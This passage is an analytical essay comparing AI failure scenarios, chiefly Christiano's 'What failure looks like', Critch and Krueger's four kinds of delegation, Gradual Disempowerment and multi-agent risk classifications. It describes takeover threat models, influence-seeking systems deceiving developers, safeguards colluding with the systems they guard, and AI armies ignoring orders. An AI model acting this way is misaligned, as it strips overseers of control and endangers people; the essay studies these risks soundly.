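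Christiano said explicitly that every machine in the story is misaligned. None of them is trying to help humans and failing because of how it interacts with the others. The adviser running the Ponzi scheme can predict that the client will be furious in a few months, but runs the scheme anyway. The story supplies part of what Critch's variants lacked, because it keeps the faulty systems and gives society much better institutions. But it still includes competition. At one point people still know how to shut everything down, but the United States won't do so unless China does too.

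Rohin Shah reviewed the two stories together and found them similar. He thought one emphasized failed coordination and the other failed intent alignment, but that both faults made the outcome much more plausible. If people eliminated either fault or made it much less severe, he would no longer find the story very plausible. Critch agreed.

On this view, failure in the two stories takes both faults, unlike in the overfished bay, where one was enough. Competition gives people a reason to hand over control before they can check the systems, and misalignment makes the handover dangerous. There is then no use asking which is the real cause, but one can still ask which is easier to fix. Shah leaned toward intent alignment for technical researchers, though he thought it mattered more which problem a given person found interesting. Christiano would probably disagree that the two faults are equally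 important, since he thought intent alignment would be enough to avoid the concern in the Production Web.

### Losing influence to systems that work as intended

Jan Kulveit and colleagues go further than Critch in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), arguing that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI system is hostile and AI improves only in small steps. Economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because they needed people to take part. Once machines are more competitive than people at nearly everything, including decision-making, art and companionship, institutions lose this reason to serve people.

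A government that relies on income tax, for example, needs healthy, educated citizens who are willing to work. If almost all its revenue comes from automated firms, it can neglect its citizens and lose very little. Something like this already happens in rentier states, which rely on income from resources such as oil. Citizens would lose their bargaining power even if every AI system in the tax office did precisely what the office wanted.

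*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* questions this argument's assumption that handing decisions to AI is bad. It points out that humans are often selfish and incompetent, so people might have more effective control over their situation if aligned AI made more of the decisions. It also asks why people couldn't deal with the problems as they emerge, unlike an AI takeover or a coup, which may become apparent only when it is too late to stop. But people can fix the problems only if those who notice them still have enough power to do so, and Kulveit and colleagues expect them to be losing that power.

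Another critic claimed that the problem would not be existential if people solved single/single alignment. He accepted that there would be trouble if every AI system literally served the mission of some institution, such as a charity, but thought that people with loyal AI systems of their own could presumably ask them how to protect their interests. A defender of the paper imagined such a conversation, in which the AI system politely confirms that its user is losing power and that only a massive reform of government would help. It then explains that it can't advise on this because its overseers are loyal to the government, and offers mental health advice instead.

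A commenter on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* proposed corrigible AI systems, which act as parts of a larger whole and serve its purposes instead of their own. Another agreed that these would help but noted that the paper takes a different view. He couldn't tell whether the paper doubts that everyone would get such a system, or that having one would be enough even if everyone did. The difference matters in the two-by-two table because, if most people have no AI system that represents them, they aren't principals at all, and better alignment doesn't help them.

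Another objection is economic: people could keep a share of the new wealth by owning index funds, or governments could tax AI and distribute the money. One respondent answered that it may be difficult to own a representative share of the economy through an index. The respondent defined "aligned" as doing roughly what the developer wants and approves of, and said the argument works under that definition, but conceded that it fails if "aligned" means carrying out the considered wishes of all humanity.

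Defenders also worry about how aligned systems would choose their successors. A faithful AI system might tell its owner that it could build a more powerful successor, but with only a 90 percent chance of being aligned. An owner with rivals may accept that risk. If ten generations each carry the same independent risk, the chance that all ten are aligned is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. A critic replied that keeping successors aligned might take a one-time effort rather than a continuing one. He added that a disaster caused by misaligned successors would hardly be an example of losing control to aligned AI.

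This last criticism is the most damaging to the claim that the failure needs no misalignment. In the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a commenter made a related point in detail, arguing that AI systems would probably be aligned well enough for their creators to prevent serious lying and tampering with measurements. The commenter also found the risk of a few humans gaining most of the power more convincing than the risk of all humans losing it. One of the paper's authors replied that he mostly agreed about the conditions that make complete disempowerment less likely. He was interested in the problem partly because it might make an AI takeover easier.

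*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the mechanism in this kind of scenario, which combines uninterrupted progress in AI with the gradual disempowerment of humans. It isn't obvious that both can continue together. If weakened institutions stopped funding research or maintaining power grids, AI progress might slow before people lost control.

### Placing the accounts

The table below applies the two questions from the fishing example to each account.

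| | Principals can keep agreements | Principals can't keep agreements |
|---|---|---|
| **AI systems serve their principals** | *Gradual Disempowerment*, if the principals are institutions that no longer need people | The Production Web as Critch reads it; *Flash War* with well-meaning systems; the profit-seeking corporations in Part I |
| **AI systems don't serve their principals** | Part II with a united humanity; most of *Another (outer) alignment failure story* | The rest of Part I, and Part II, in a divided world; the Production Web as Christiano and Kosoy read it |

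The Production Web's placement in the table is the most disputed. Christiano and Critch agreed on what its automated chief executive does, but Christiano called it misaligned and Critch called it highly, though not perfectly, aligned. The placement affects what people would try first, since Christiano would repair the chief executive and Critch would help the boards reach a deal.

*Another (outer) alignment failure story* clearly belongs in the lower row, but its column is less certain. It belongs mostly on the left because the treaties and regulations hold. But the failure to agree on a pause belongs on the right, and Christiano listed deals between governments among the ways people could have avoided the outcome.

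Part II appears in both columns because, in Christiano's view, agreement among humans would only delay the failure. Hanson would accept that AI systems may sometimes fail their principals, but he saw no good reason to expect a catastrophe from it, so his objection applies to the whole lower row.

*Gradual Disempowerment* is harder to place because its column depends on who counts as a principal. If the principals are individual people with their own AI systems, they could protect themselves by agreeing to reserve some power for humans, and the failure occurs only if that agreement breaks down. If the principals are firms and ministries, they can keep every agreement with one another and still stop needing everyone else. In the bay, the two companies could respect their quota and their AI systems could report every fish honestly, but the former boat crews would still have lost their jobs and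 any say in how the companies fish.

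## How far the stories anticipated classification by number

A novelist writing a century ago could have anticipated modern traffic jams in four ways. The first, and by far the easiest, was to describe a city full of cars. The second was to blame the city's delays on the number of cars. The third was to distinguish trouble that one car can have alone, such as skidding on ice, from trouble that takes many cars, such as a jam. The fourth was to recommend a different remedy for each, better tyres for skidding and traffic lights for jams.

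Christiano could have anticipated the four kinds of delegation in the same four ways. The table shows which of them appear in each part of *What failure looks like*.

| | Part I | Part II |
|---|---|---|
| Describes many humans and many AI systems | Yes | Yes |
| Blames the failure on their number | Partly | No, though numbers make it worse |
| Distinguishes cases by number | No | Mentions the difference and sets it aside |
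| Recommends different remedies for different numbers | No | One hint |

### The passages behind the verdicts

Both parts describe a world with many actors. In Part I, the general public vaguely senses that something has gone wrong and pushes for misguided reforms, elites argue about whether things are going well, and some states slow down while others don't. In Part II, automated companies, police forces and armies eventually fail together.

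In Part I, the failure depends only partly on the number of humans and AI systems. Its main cause is that measurable goals become easier to pursue. This requires only one human and one system, though Christiano expected it to combine with institutions and social habits that already favour such goals. Numbers matter later, when states that slow down fall behind and "millions of optimizers" oppose large-scale repairs.

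In Part II, the danger grows with the number of patterns that get a chance to appear, which can be huge even if people only ever use one AI system. Christiano wrote that the important feature is that "we instantiate lots of patterns" capable of sophisticated reasoning, some of which may seek influence. This may seem to refer to the number of AI systems, but a pattern in this sense isn't the same as a system to which somebody delegates. His examples of influence-seeking patterns are organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth, and he thought such patterns could come to dominate the behaviour of a larger system. One AI system could contain several, just as one ministry can contain several corrupt officials.

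Part I sorts goals by how easy they are to measure and doesn't distinguish cases by number. Christiano listed five pairs of easy and hard goals, and four of them concern a single person. For instance, it is easier to reduce someone's feeling of uncertainty than to increase their knowledge, and easier to increase their wealth on paper than their control over resources. The other pair, reported crime and actual crime, involves a police force and everyone it serves, so sorting by number would have separated it from the rest.

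Part II mentions the difference between a single computer and an economy of interacting agents, but only to say that the concern exists in both.

The remedies in Part I are to notice when a proxy fails, improve it, and restrict manipulation and abuse. They are the same for one police chief as for a thousand. Christiano didn't conclude in the post that states should slow down together, though that would be a natural conclusion, since a state that slows down alone falls behind. In Part II, his remark about avoiding end-to-end optimization suggests that the number of separately built systems could matter for prevention, but he didn't develop the point.

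Some commenters came closer to classifying scenarios by number. In one of Wei Dai's five scenarios, AI-managed companies can merge easily because they don't have the coordination costs that humans have. Some countries forbid such mergers, but others allow them in order to gain a competitive advantage. Eventually a single AI system controls a whole economy, and it goes on to overpower humanity. Competition among many humans reduces the number of AI systems, and this reduction makes the remaining system dangerous. Christiano said the scenario would make his stories worse without changing "the broad outline".

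Carl Shulman imagined a world in which AI systems take over the United States and China, while Japan's AI systems and robot army remain under human control. Both kinds of state continue to exist, so describing this outcome requires counting the centres of power. In his reply to Dai, Christiano sorted problems by whether they came from a failure of intent alignment, rather than by number.

### The multiplicity thesis

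The most important thing that Critch and Krueger added is an account of how one kind of delegation turns into another. Their *multiplicity thesis* starts when people have found a way for one human stakeholder to delegate effectively to one powerful AI system. Soon afterwards, they argue, other people will probably have incentives to get a share of the control, and the system's creators or other institutions will probably have incentives to reproduce what it can do. There are four pathways:

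- Outsiders want to own the system or share control of it, because it can have such a large effect.
- The creators disagree about how to use it.
- The creators copy the system and sell the copies.
- Other research groups see what the system can do and build their own.

The first two pathways add humans and lead to multi/single delegation. The other two add AI systems and lead to multi/multi delegation. None of them leads to single/multi delegation, but a company can reach it by running many copies of an AI system for its own use, as OpenAI did with the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

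The thesis predicts incentives, and people don't always act on their incentives. An owner could refuse to sell copies, or a government could forbid the sale. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Critch said that some people accept the thesis and conclude that the first powerful system should prevent anyone from building a second. He thought this was logically valid but politically and socially "crazy". He wouldn't worry about one of ten laboratories succeeding if they were all working out how to delegate safely, but if they were all planning a safe takeover of the world, he would worry that one might think it had found a way.

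Nothing in the 2019 post corresponds to the multiplicity thesis. Christiano assumed that AI was already in wide use and didn't explain how it had spread. He also assumed that intent alignment remains unsolved, which is nearly the opposite of the thesis's starting point, where delegation to a single system works.

Critch said on the podcast that until researchers can align a powerful system with one user, companies can't ship it as a product, because they can't get it to do what anybody wants. Once researchers can do that, he argued, companies can sell the system, so it leaves the laboratory and there is no time left to prepare for a world with many systems.

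Part II contradicts that last claim, because a developer would release an influence-seeking system that was still behaving well. Anthropic released models whose severe misalignment its audits had missed, which supports Christiano here. Many people could therefore be delegating to many AI systems before those systems are aligned, and would have to deal with the problems of multiplicity and misalignment at once.

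### Remedies that depend on the number

Critch and Krueger also recommend different work for different numbers of humans and AI systems, which is the fourth thing Christiano didn't do. A person who oversees an AI system alone can decide to switch it off, but if a committee oversees it, someone has to decide whether a shutdown needs every member's consent or whether any member can order one. Requiring everyone's consent makes it harder to stop a dangerous system. But if any member can stop it, members who disagree about whether it is working properly may shut it down so often that it becomes useless.

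Multi/multi delegation adds the problem of understanding somebody else's system. A government may want to inspect a foreign company's system, and the company may want to keep its secrets. Critch and Krueger ask how the government can respect the company's privacy, and how it should use a small number of inspections to answer its most pressing questions.

Even so, twelve of their twenty-nine research directions concern single/single delegation and only four concern multi/multi. They expected work on the simplest kind to help with the others. On the podcast, Critch compared studying single/single delegation to learning whether clay or wood will hold up a house before building one. But he expected companies to do much of the single/single work anyway, since it is profitable. He thought they would neglect getting AI systems with different owners to cooperate, especially across borders, where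 no regulator can impose the same rules on everyone.

### Will people coordinate in time?

Someone can accept the multiplicity thesis and still be optimistic. Critch and Krueger describe one such view, in which people with powerful single/single systems use ordinary politics to agree on how to use them safely. Their main example is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Countries signed it in 1987, only fourteen years after scientists discovered the damage. Another example is the Internet Engineering Task Force, which has created and governed the internet's basic protocols without a formal hierarchy.

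Critch and Krueger's example for the pessimistic view is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, a sudden stock market collapse caused by competing traders' use of automated trading systems. If AI systems could interact in many more areas of life, similar effects could be much larger and hard to foresee. They also mention the First World War, in which generals' tactics lagged behind machine guns and mustard gas.

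They add a thought experiment in which half of humanity suddenly becomes able to think a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might advance enormously. But even if everyone's mind worked well, polluting industries could quickly ruin the environment if they sped up more than the rest of the economy, and the upheaval could tempt many groups to seize power.

The Montreal Protocol is less reassuring if Christiano was right to expect only about a year between things going badly wrong and a takeover, since a treaty that took fourteen years would come far too late. The flash crash is a better example of speed. It also supports the idea that the number of systems can cause trouble, since a trading system can do what its owner wants and still contribute to a crash. But we can't infer much from it about whether people could recover from a larger failure.

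Critch and Krueger didn't choose between the two views, but they made the value judgement that it is wise to think through the technical problems of multi/multi delegation before the world becomes unstable enough to need the answers. Part I of the 2019 post is closer to the pessimistic view.

### Uncoordinated development

Critch and Krueger's classification of catastrophes uses number in one place, its first question, which is whether a single team was mainly responsible for developing the AI technology involved. If not, the case is *type 1a*, uncoordinated development. The classification covers technology that is *prepotent* and would also leave conditions in which humans can't survive. Prepotent technology would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and people couldn't stop or reverse the change.

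In Critch and Krueger's example, Group A runs a powerful AI system that manages machine learning projects online. The system lacks one key ability, so it isn't prepotent. Group B then publishes an algorithm that provides this ability, and Group A's system finds and uses it. Neither group built the dangerous combination alone, and each may have had good local reasons to carry on even if some of its members saw the risk. Critch and Krueger compare this to countries that keep burning fossil fuels, and warn that "AI pollution" could accumulate in the same way.

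On the podcast, Critch said he thought most of the most likely risks were of this type, though he found them hard to define and didn't know how to solve them. He compared them to a case where a patient gets a large bill after seeing a neurologist because nobody got the insurer's approval beforehand. The patient, the administrator and the doctor could each have checked. None of them wanted this, and it isn't clear who is to blame.

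Type 1a depends on how many teams develop the technology, whereas the four kinds of delegation depend on how many people use it. If twenty governments each give orders to their own copy of one company's system, the delegation is multi/multi when we count each copy as a system, but one team is responsible for the technology. Conversely, one government could assemble a dangerous system from parts made by ten teams. So even if both 2019 stories are multi/multi, they aren't necessarily type 1a. Part I probably is type 1a, because its catastrophe comes from many products and institutions that no one designed as a whole.

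Part II is harder to place. Critch and Krueger describe several of its main elements, but under types that assume one responsible team:

- **Unrecognized prepotence (type 1b):** a selection process may favour AI systems that hide abilities humans would consider dangerous.
- **Unrecognized misalignment (type 1c):** a system may deceive its developers into thinking that it is aligned.
- **Involuntary deployment (type 1d):** a conflict between humans may weaken them so much that they can no longer control a system that is already in use.

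These three types closely resemble Part II's influence-seekers that look harmless and its catastrophe that begins in a period of weakness. Critch and Krueger could describe the same dangers with a single developer, which supports the conclusion that Part II doesn't depend on the number of systems. Only Part II's cascade from system to system has no counterpart among the three types.

### Economic displacement and Part I

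The risk in Critch and Krueger that most resembles Part I is *type 2b*, the economic displacement of humans. The "2" means it is a social condition that makes the catastrophes in the first group more likely.

The type 2b story begins with machines gradually replacing human workers, until non-human entities do most of the trading and consuming. Critch and Krueger call this bleak but not yet a threat to human survival. Then autonomous corporations outcompete and replace human institutions. Idealists may have founded some of them to make finance or manufacturing more efficient or transparent. Others move into mining, oil and forestry and supply the rest with raw materials. Once some group of corporations can sustain and expand an economy without people, humans have nothing to offer in trade and so no leverage over them. At that point the machine economy as a whole may be prepotent, although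 nobody in particular is responsible for it, and type 2b has turned into type 1a.

| | Part I | Type 2b |
|---|---|---|
| What drives the change | Trial and error aimed at measurable goals | Machines outcompeting workers and institutions |
| What people lose | The ability to steer society by reasoning | Their economic leverage |
| Whether the systems still need people | Yes, to produce good scores | No, once the machine economy sustains itself |
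| How it ends | Human values have little influence | Resource use or waste may kill everyone |

The third row shows the most important difference. In Part I, a police system may deceive or coerce citizens, but it can't ignore them, because their complaints and their reported sense of security make up its score. In type 2b, people no longer matter to the corporations even as a source of scores. Type 2b can also occur without a bad proxy, since a corporation that mines copper efficiently may be doing what its founder wanted.

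The two can happen together, as in another of Critch and Krueger's examples. Alice runs a small business and writes a blog to attract clients. Other businesses in her industry pay specialists to make their blogs rank highly in search engines, so she pays a firm to choose her layout. After she falls too far behind in the rankings, she lets the firm write her headlines too. Eventually it writes whole posts for her by imitating more successful companies.

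A reader of Part I would notice that the search ranking is a proxy for what clients find useful, and that Alice has stopped asking whether her blog helps them. Critch and Krueger focus instead on the role that Alice couldn't keep. They use the example to motivate research into economic and social roles in which nobody has much reason to replace a human with an AI system. A better proxy might improve the blog without giving Alice her job back.

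Part I anticipated the gradual loss of control in type 2b and some of the competition, but not its central mechanism. Critch's Production Web, which came a year after type 2b, is a much closer match.

### Did the post influence the classification?

There is no documented line of influence from the 2019 post to the four kinds of delegation. Critch and Krueger don't cite the post, though they cite other work by Christiano. They also cite an Alignment Forum post that they looked up on 30 July 2019, more than four months after his appeared, so they can't have left his out because it was informal or came too late.

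The labels can't have come from the post, since Critch was already using them in his Berkeley course in 2018. If the post had any influence, it was on the scenarios. In the acknowledgements, Critch thanks Christiano and seventeen others for conversations about existential risk from AI that each lasted at least three hours. Ideas may have passed between the two in either direction, but nobody has published a record of what they discussed.

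A missing citation is also weak evidence that somebody hadn't read a work. Allan Dafoe gave editorial feedback on Critch and Krueger's work, yet they don't cite the essay on "structural risk" that he wrote with Remco Zwetsloot. Nor do they cite Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, which describes advanced AI as many services instead of one agent, or David Manheim's 2019 paper on multiparty failures. They do cite an earlier paper by Manheim and Scott Garrabrant on how proxies fail.

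The title of *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* is the best evidence that Critch had the 2019 post in mind at some point. Its first five words are Christiano's title with "Multipolar" added, which suggests that Critch thought the original left something out. But he wrote the paper in 2021, after he and Krueger published their classification.

In the same essay, Critch lists earlier work that explains AI risk by processes instead of by particular agents. The list includes type 2b and Zwetsloot and Dafoe's essay but not the 2019 post. The post may have been left out because Part II blames particular influence-seeking systems, so it isn't an obvious example of such work. People who discuss the same worry with the same colleagues can easily arrive at similar stories, so without a citation or a statement from Critch, the similarity doesn't show that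 one came from the other.

### How other writers compare

Plenty of writers had already described a world of many AI systems. In 1951 Alan Turing imagined thinking machines that would "converse with each other to sharpen their wits" and eventually take control. Critch and Krueger credit him with arguing that a machine economy could become unstoppable. In 2016 the blogger Scott Alexander described an "ascended economy", a network of companies that operate without humans and gradually come to disregard human values. His idea is closer to type 2b than Part I is.

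Zwetsloot and Dafoe went further than Christiano in blaming relations between the parties. Critch's 2021 essay uses their idea to explain *Flash War*, his story of a war set off by a faulty detection system. Better detection would make the accident less likely, but the countries would still be relying on threats of annihilation because they distrusted each other and had no way to de-escalate. Critch suggests that Zwetsloot and Dafoe might call this condition a structural risk. The example locates a cause in the relationship between two parties and gives that cause its own remedy, which the 2019 post mostly doesn't do. But the example doesn't sort cases by how many humans and AI systems there are.

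Manheim's paper comes closer to classifying failures by number, because it deals specifically with failures that involve more than one party. But separating failures with one party from those with several is still coarser than the four kinds of delegation, which count humans and AI systems separately.

Most technical research agendas of the time didn't address the number of humans. Critch and Krueger review five agendas and say that four, including a 2018 agenda Krueger helped write, don't directly address AI systems that serve multiple stakeholders. The fifth, from 2015, has a section on law and ethics that they think could count. Christiano's failure to distinguish cases by number was therefore normal for 2019, and he described a world with many humans more fully than these agendas did.

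## What the stories and the four kinds leave unclassified

The label "single/single" covers both a burglar who plans break-ins with one AI system and a driver who asks a navigation app for a route. Any count of humans and AI systems will miss differences like this. Some of the missing details appear in the 2019 stories, but other dangers hardly appear there.

### Details that a count can't record

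In *What failure looks like*, automated law enforcement eventually suppresses complaints and coerces citizens. If one police force uses one product, this is single/single delegation however the force treats citizens, because the citizens delegated nothing.

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, includes a story in which most of the harm falls on such people. Employers screen job applicants with a public algorithm that predicts whether each one is likely to be arrested in the next year. Innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find work, and more of them turn to theft. The police use the same algorithm and so arrest more unemployed people, and news of the arrests makes the next predictions worse. Critch and Russell suggest that any plan for making an AI system benefit society involves at least four players: the system, its creators, its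 users and the rest of society. The four kinds of delegation cover only the system and its users. Adding the number of other people affected wouldn't help much, because their protection depends on whether they can complain, leave or vote.

AI systems can also delegate to one another. A ministry might ask one system to build one of the automated safeguards in Part II, and that system might then put several others to work on inspections. This is single/multi, as it would be if the ministry instructed every system itself, although its officials would then know what they had asked for. The first half of the label refers only to humans, so it can't show one AI system instructing another. Critch and Krueger raise a related difficulty in a footnote. They imagine that System A builds System B, which makes the Earth unsurvivable, and ask whether System A brought this about. They leave the question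 open, but point out that a scientific claim that a system won't cause such a disaster needs an answer to it.

The army in Part II is single/multi both before and after its systems ignore an order, because the generals keep their rank and the systems are still running. Investors in Part I are in a similar position, and Christiano put "own" in quotation marks when he described their shares. Critch and Krueger can describe what the generals have lost only by using their separate idea of control.

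The label also doesn't change as a story unfolds. Part II begins with many institutions delegating to useful, harmless-looking systems and ends with powerful systems that serve no one. The multiplicity thesis explains how one human or one AI system becomes several, but it doesn't cover this ending, and none of the four kinds has zero humans. Critch and Krueger's account of catastrophes handles change better, because it allows for an AI technology already in use to become transformative, then unstoppable, then unsurvivable. They call each step a deployment event, even if nobody deploys anything new.

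The four kinds don't cover AI systems with no human principal, and this gap is especially obvious in Carl Shulman's mixed world, where AI systems rule the United States and China while Japan's still obey humans. He thought this world could arise if several centres of power were so evenly balanced that AI systems took over some of them before the others solved alignment. Japan's relation to its own systems is ordinary delegation, but the American systems have no principal. Japan's future would depend heavily on its relation with those foreign systems, which isn't delegation.

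### Wei Dai's five scenarios

Wei Dai offered his five scenarios in the top comment under *What failure looks like*, because he thought AI could go wrong in so many ways that even a story this broad might not cover most of the danger:

1. AI-powered propaganda makes all humans effectively insane.
2. Groups of humans colonise the universe and build utopias, some of them terrible and others much worse than what people could have built instead.
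3. AI-managed companies merge until one AI system runs a whole economy and overpowers humanity.
4. AI systems lock in a version of human values, either because fixed values make merging easier or to protect those values from manipulation. The version they lock in turns out to be terrible.
5. The stereotyped catastrophe happens after all, for instance because a lot of spare computing hardware is already available when researchers find the last missing piece of general AI.

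Christiano treated the third and fifth as aggravating factors and the other three as different problems, which he thought aligned AI might help with. He wanted to describe failure in a world where business goes on more or less as usual, so that readers could separate doubts about whether there was any risk from doubts about aggravating factors, such as very fast progress, war or people not paying attention.

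Dai would have swapped the categories of two of the scenarios. He thought the merging of AI-managed companies was a separate problem from intent alignment, and that mass propaganda was an extreme case of Part I. He also asked what people should do differently depending on a problem's category. Christiano didn't reply to that question in the thread.

Both were partly right, because Christiano was sorting the scenarios by what would prevent them and Dai by how they come about. A propagandist's AI system may be doing what the propagandist wants, so solving intent alignment wouldn't stop it, as Christiano's sorting implies. But the propaganda would succeed because persuading people is easier to measure than helping them find out what is true, which is the reason Part I gives. Christiano had thanked Dai in the post for making that example clear. In the third scenario, companies could merge under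 obedient AI systems, but the final takeover requires a system that isn't obedient.

Counting humans and AI systems helps with the third scenario but not much with the utopias, where each group gets what it asked for but asked for the wrong thing.

### Conflict, misuse, war and whose wishes count

Rivals in the 2019 post mostly want similar things, such as growth and security, and fall behind if they slow down. The post contains little about principals whose values conflict. In the comments, Tobias Baumann listed widespread failures of cooperation and conflicts between powerful actors among the serious issues Christiano had left out. He also doubted that AI would necessarily make the problems in the post worse, because people and organisations already chase measurable goals and seek influence.

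A faithful AI system can make a conflict of interest worse. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, give the example of an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose one later and cancel the rest. This pleases the user but prevents everyone else from booking a table.

Hammond and colleagues also describe two sets of simulations. In one, language models shared fishing grounds, pastures or the right to pollute, and even the most advanced models avoided collapse in only 54 percent of cases. In the other, models ran eight imaginary countries. All five models tested escalated conflicts to some extent, even when they started from neutral conditions and had peaceful options. Governments wouldn't necessarily follow a model's advice, so these results are weak evidence about real wars, but they show that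 conflict can grow between AI systems that nobody trained to seek it.

In Part II, war matters mainly because it creates a period when society can't recover if automated systems break down. In his reply to Dai, Christiano listed war among the aggravating factors. Critch and Russell instead tell a story in which AI makes war more likely. Several governments use one company's software to negotiate treaties, and the company has trained it to increase usage. The software keeps settling small disputes that worry individual officials, while making the agreements so complicated that the governments can't manage without it. Trade slowly declines, and wars become more frequent because countries have less to gain from cooperating. This is a proxy failure like those in Part I, but it also leads to deaths in wars that no AI system was aiming to cause.

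Deliberate misuse is almost absent from the 2019 stories. Their institutions want profit, good crime figures or grateful voters, and the damage follows from that. Critch and Krueger include people who knowingly release a catastrophic technology, perhaps because they don't care whether humanity survives, hope to threaten an enemy, or have been persuaded by a confusing moral argument, possibly one written by an AI system. The number of humans and AI systems doesn't indicate any of these motives.

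The stories also leave open whose wishes an AI system should follow when its principals disagree. Christiano's definition of intent alignment has only one operator, so it can't settle this. The problem arises in multi/single delegation, but that label doesn't settle it either. Critch and Russell show how hard it is to find an answer, even with a well-meaning mediator. Suppose Alice and Bob share control of a powerful system but expect different things to happen. The mediator can propose a deal that, like a bet, looks good to both of them but will turn out badly for Bob. If the mediator refuses to propose such deals, Bob may walk away. People therefore sometimes have to choose between an arrangement that everyone accepts and one that treats everyone equally over time.

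### Two later classifications

Critch and Russell classify harm on the scale of a whole society by who is accountable for it. They use a series of yes-or-no questions about the technology's creators, and the answers lead to one of six types:

- **Diffusion of responsibility:** no unified group is mainly accountable for creating the technology.
- **Bigger than expected:** the creators didn't expect it to have a major effect on society.
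- **Worse than expected:** they expected a major effect, but not a substantial risk.
- **Willful indifference:** they expected the risk and went ahead without intending harm.
- **Criminal weaponization:** they intended harm and weren't acting for a state.
- **State weaponization:** they intended harm and were acting for a state.

The first question closely resembles the one that begins Critch and Krueger's classification of catastrophes. But the later scheme isn't limited to human extinction, and it has separate types for criminals and states.

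Hammond and colleagues distinguish three failure modes among several AI systems, based on the systems' objectives and whether people want the systems to cooperate.

Systems *miscoordinate* when they have the same goal but can't act together to achieve it. In one experiment, two models had to make way for an emergency vehicle. The researchers had trained one on American rules, under which drivers pull over to the right, and the other on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

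*Conflict* happens when systems have different goals and end up with an outcome that could have been better for one of them without being worse for any other. The overfishing in the simulations is an example.

*Collusion* is cooperation that people don't want. German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017, and their margins rose by 28 percent in places with two competitors. Hammond and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the algorithms had learned to keep prices high together.

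They add seven risk factors that can lead to these failures, such as private information, feedback loops and security weaknesses. Before classifying anything, they exclude any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with one AI system, and they name alignment as one of the problems this excludes.

The table sorts four episodes from the 2019 post under all three schemes. It counts by institution and product, and assumes that one team built the systems in each of the first three episodes.

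| Episode | By number | By accountability | By multi-agent failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A police system coerces citizens | Single/single | Worse than expected, or willful indifference if its makers foresaw the harm | Excluded |
| A safeguard fails to stop the system it guards | Single/multi | Worse than expected | Collusion if they cooperate, otherwise a security problem |
| An army's systems ignore an order | Single/multi | Worse than expected, or state weaponization if its makers meant it to do harm and knew the risk | Collusion if they refuse together |
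| A war sets off a cascade of automation failures | Multi/multi | Diffusion of responsibility | No failure mode, only risk factors |

The cascade fits none of the failure modes because it doesn't depend on the systems' objectives. Hammond and colleagues likewise assign the flash crash of 2010 to none of their three modes, and explain it by network effects and destabilising dynamics. Critch and Russell use the same crash as an example of diffuse responsibility.

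### Which gaps the later schemes close

Sorting by accountability can include misuse, and war as something a state does with AI. It also helps distinguish cases by scale, whereas the four kinds label both two copies of a system and a million copies "multi". Critch and Russell point out that a bot can send one person to Central Park for a pleasant lunch break, but a million copies giving the same advice will make the park unbearable. A developer who didn't foresee the crowding has built something with a bigger impact than expected.

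Sorting by accountability loses the difference between Christiano's two stories. If a single team trusts a system, the result is worse than expected whether the system pursues a bad proxy or deceives the team to gain influence. If many teams are involved, both stories become cases of diffuse responsibility. People would want to know which story they were in, because improving the measure might help with a bad proxy but would only give an influence-seeking system a new test to pass.

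The scheme can also fail to distinguish an army that obeys orders from one that ignores them, because it depends on what the creators expected and intended. If a state knowingly builds a dangerous weapon, the type is state weaponization whether the weapon attacks the enemy as intended or its commanders lose control of it.

It also fits users awkwardly. The questions concern the people who created the technology, but in Critch and Russell's example of criminal use, someone adapts a delivery drone's software to carry explosives. The original makers intended no harm, so the example fits only if the person who adapts the software also counts as a creator.

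Hammond and colleagues describe relations between AI systems better than the four kinds do. A safeguard that secretly helps the system it should be watching is a clear case of collusion, whereas "single/multi" covers both that safeguard and one that works perfectly. The distinction matters because many proposals for making AI safe depend on AI systems *not* cooperating. Hammond and colleagues also cover conflict between principals whose AI systems are faithful.

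The main gap in the four kinds is that much of the 2019 post falls outside them. A bad proxy needs only one AI system, and so does an influence-seeking policy that performs well in training. The definition of collusion as unwanted cooperation also leaves open whose wishes count. The owners of the German petrol stations presumably didn't mind the higher margins. The cooperation was unwanted only by drivers, who had delegated nothing to the algorithms.

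None of the three schemes properly classifies AI systems that delegate to other AI systems. Collusion covers two systems that work together against people's wishes, but not a chain in which each system, in good faith, passes on a slightly distorted version of what its principal wanted.

### The four kinds as a way to organise research

Critch and Krueger could fairly reply that they made the four kinds to organise research, not to sort stories. They wanted to help researchers see how progress in one area might help in others. Within each kind, for example, they expected that understanding AI systems better would make them easier to instruct, and that better understanding and instruction would both make them easier to control.

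For that purpose, several of the gaps are not faults. A research heading can stay the same when a story changes, since a researcher can move from studying committees to studying competing systems under the same heading. The generals who lose control are covered, because control is a separate research topic. Critch and Krueger include misuse and war elsewhere in their work, among the ways a catastrophe could happen, and they discuss the possible harmful side effects of every research direction they propose. They deliberately avoided the question of what would benefit humanity, and chose survival as their aim partly because people with different values might still agree on it.

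The defence is less convincing for AI systems that delegate to other AI systems. To show that a system is safe, a researcher has to know whether it is also responsible for the systems it builds, and Critch and Krueger left that question open.

The four kinds also leave out people who delegate nothing. If research only helps principals understand, instruct and control their AI systems, it will also help a police force that wants to coerce citizens do so more effectively. Critch and Krueger partly address this by calling for people and institutions with different political and ethical views to oversee powerful systems. That would make some outsiders principals, but only if those who already control the systems allow it.

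Because they focus on survival, they also exclude futures in which humans survive but don't flourish, partly to avoid arguing about what counts as a bad future. This leaves out Dai's disappointing utopias and badly chosen permanent values. It may also leave out the ending of Part I, in which people could still be alive as civilisation spreads through the stars, with human values as one weak force among many.
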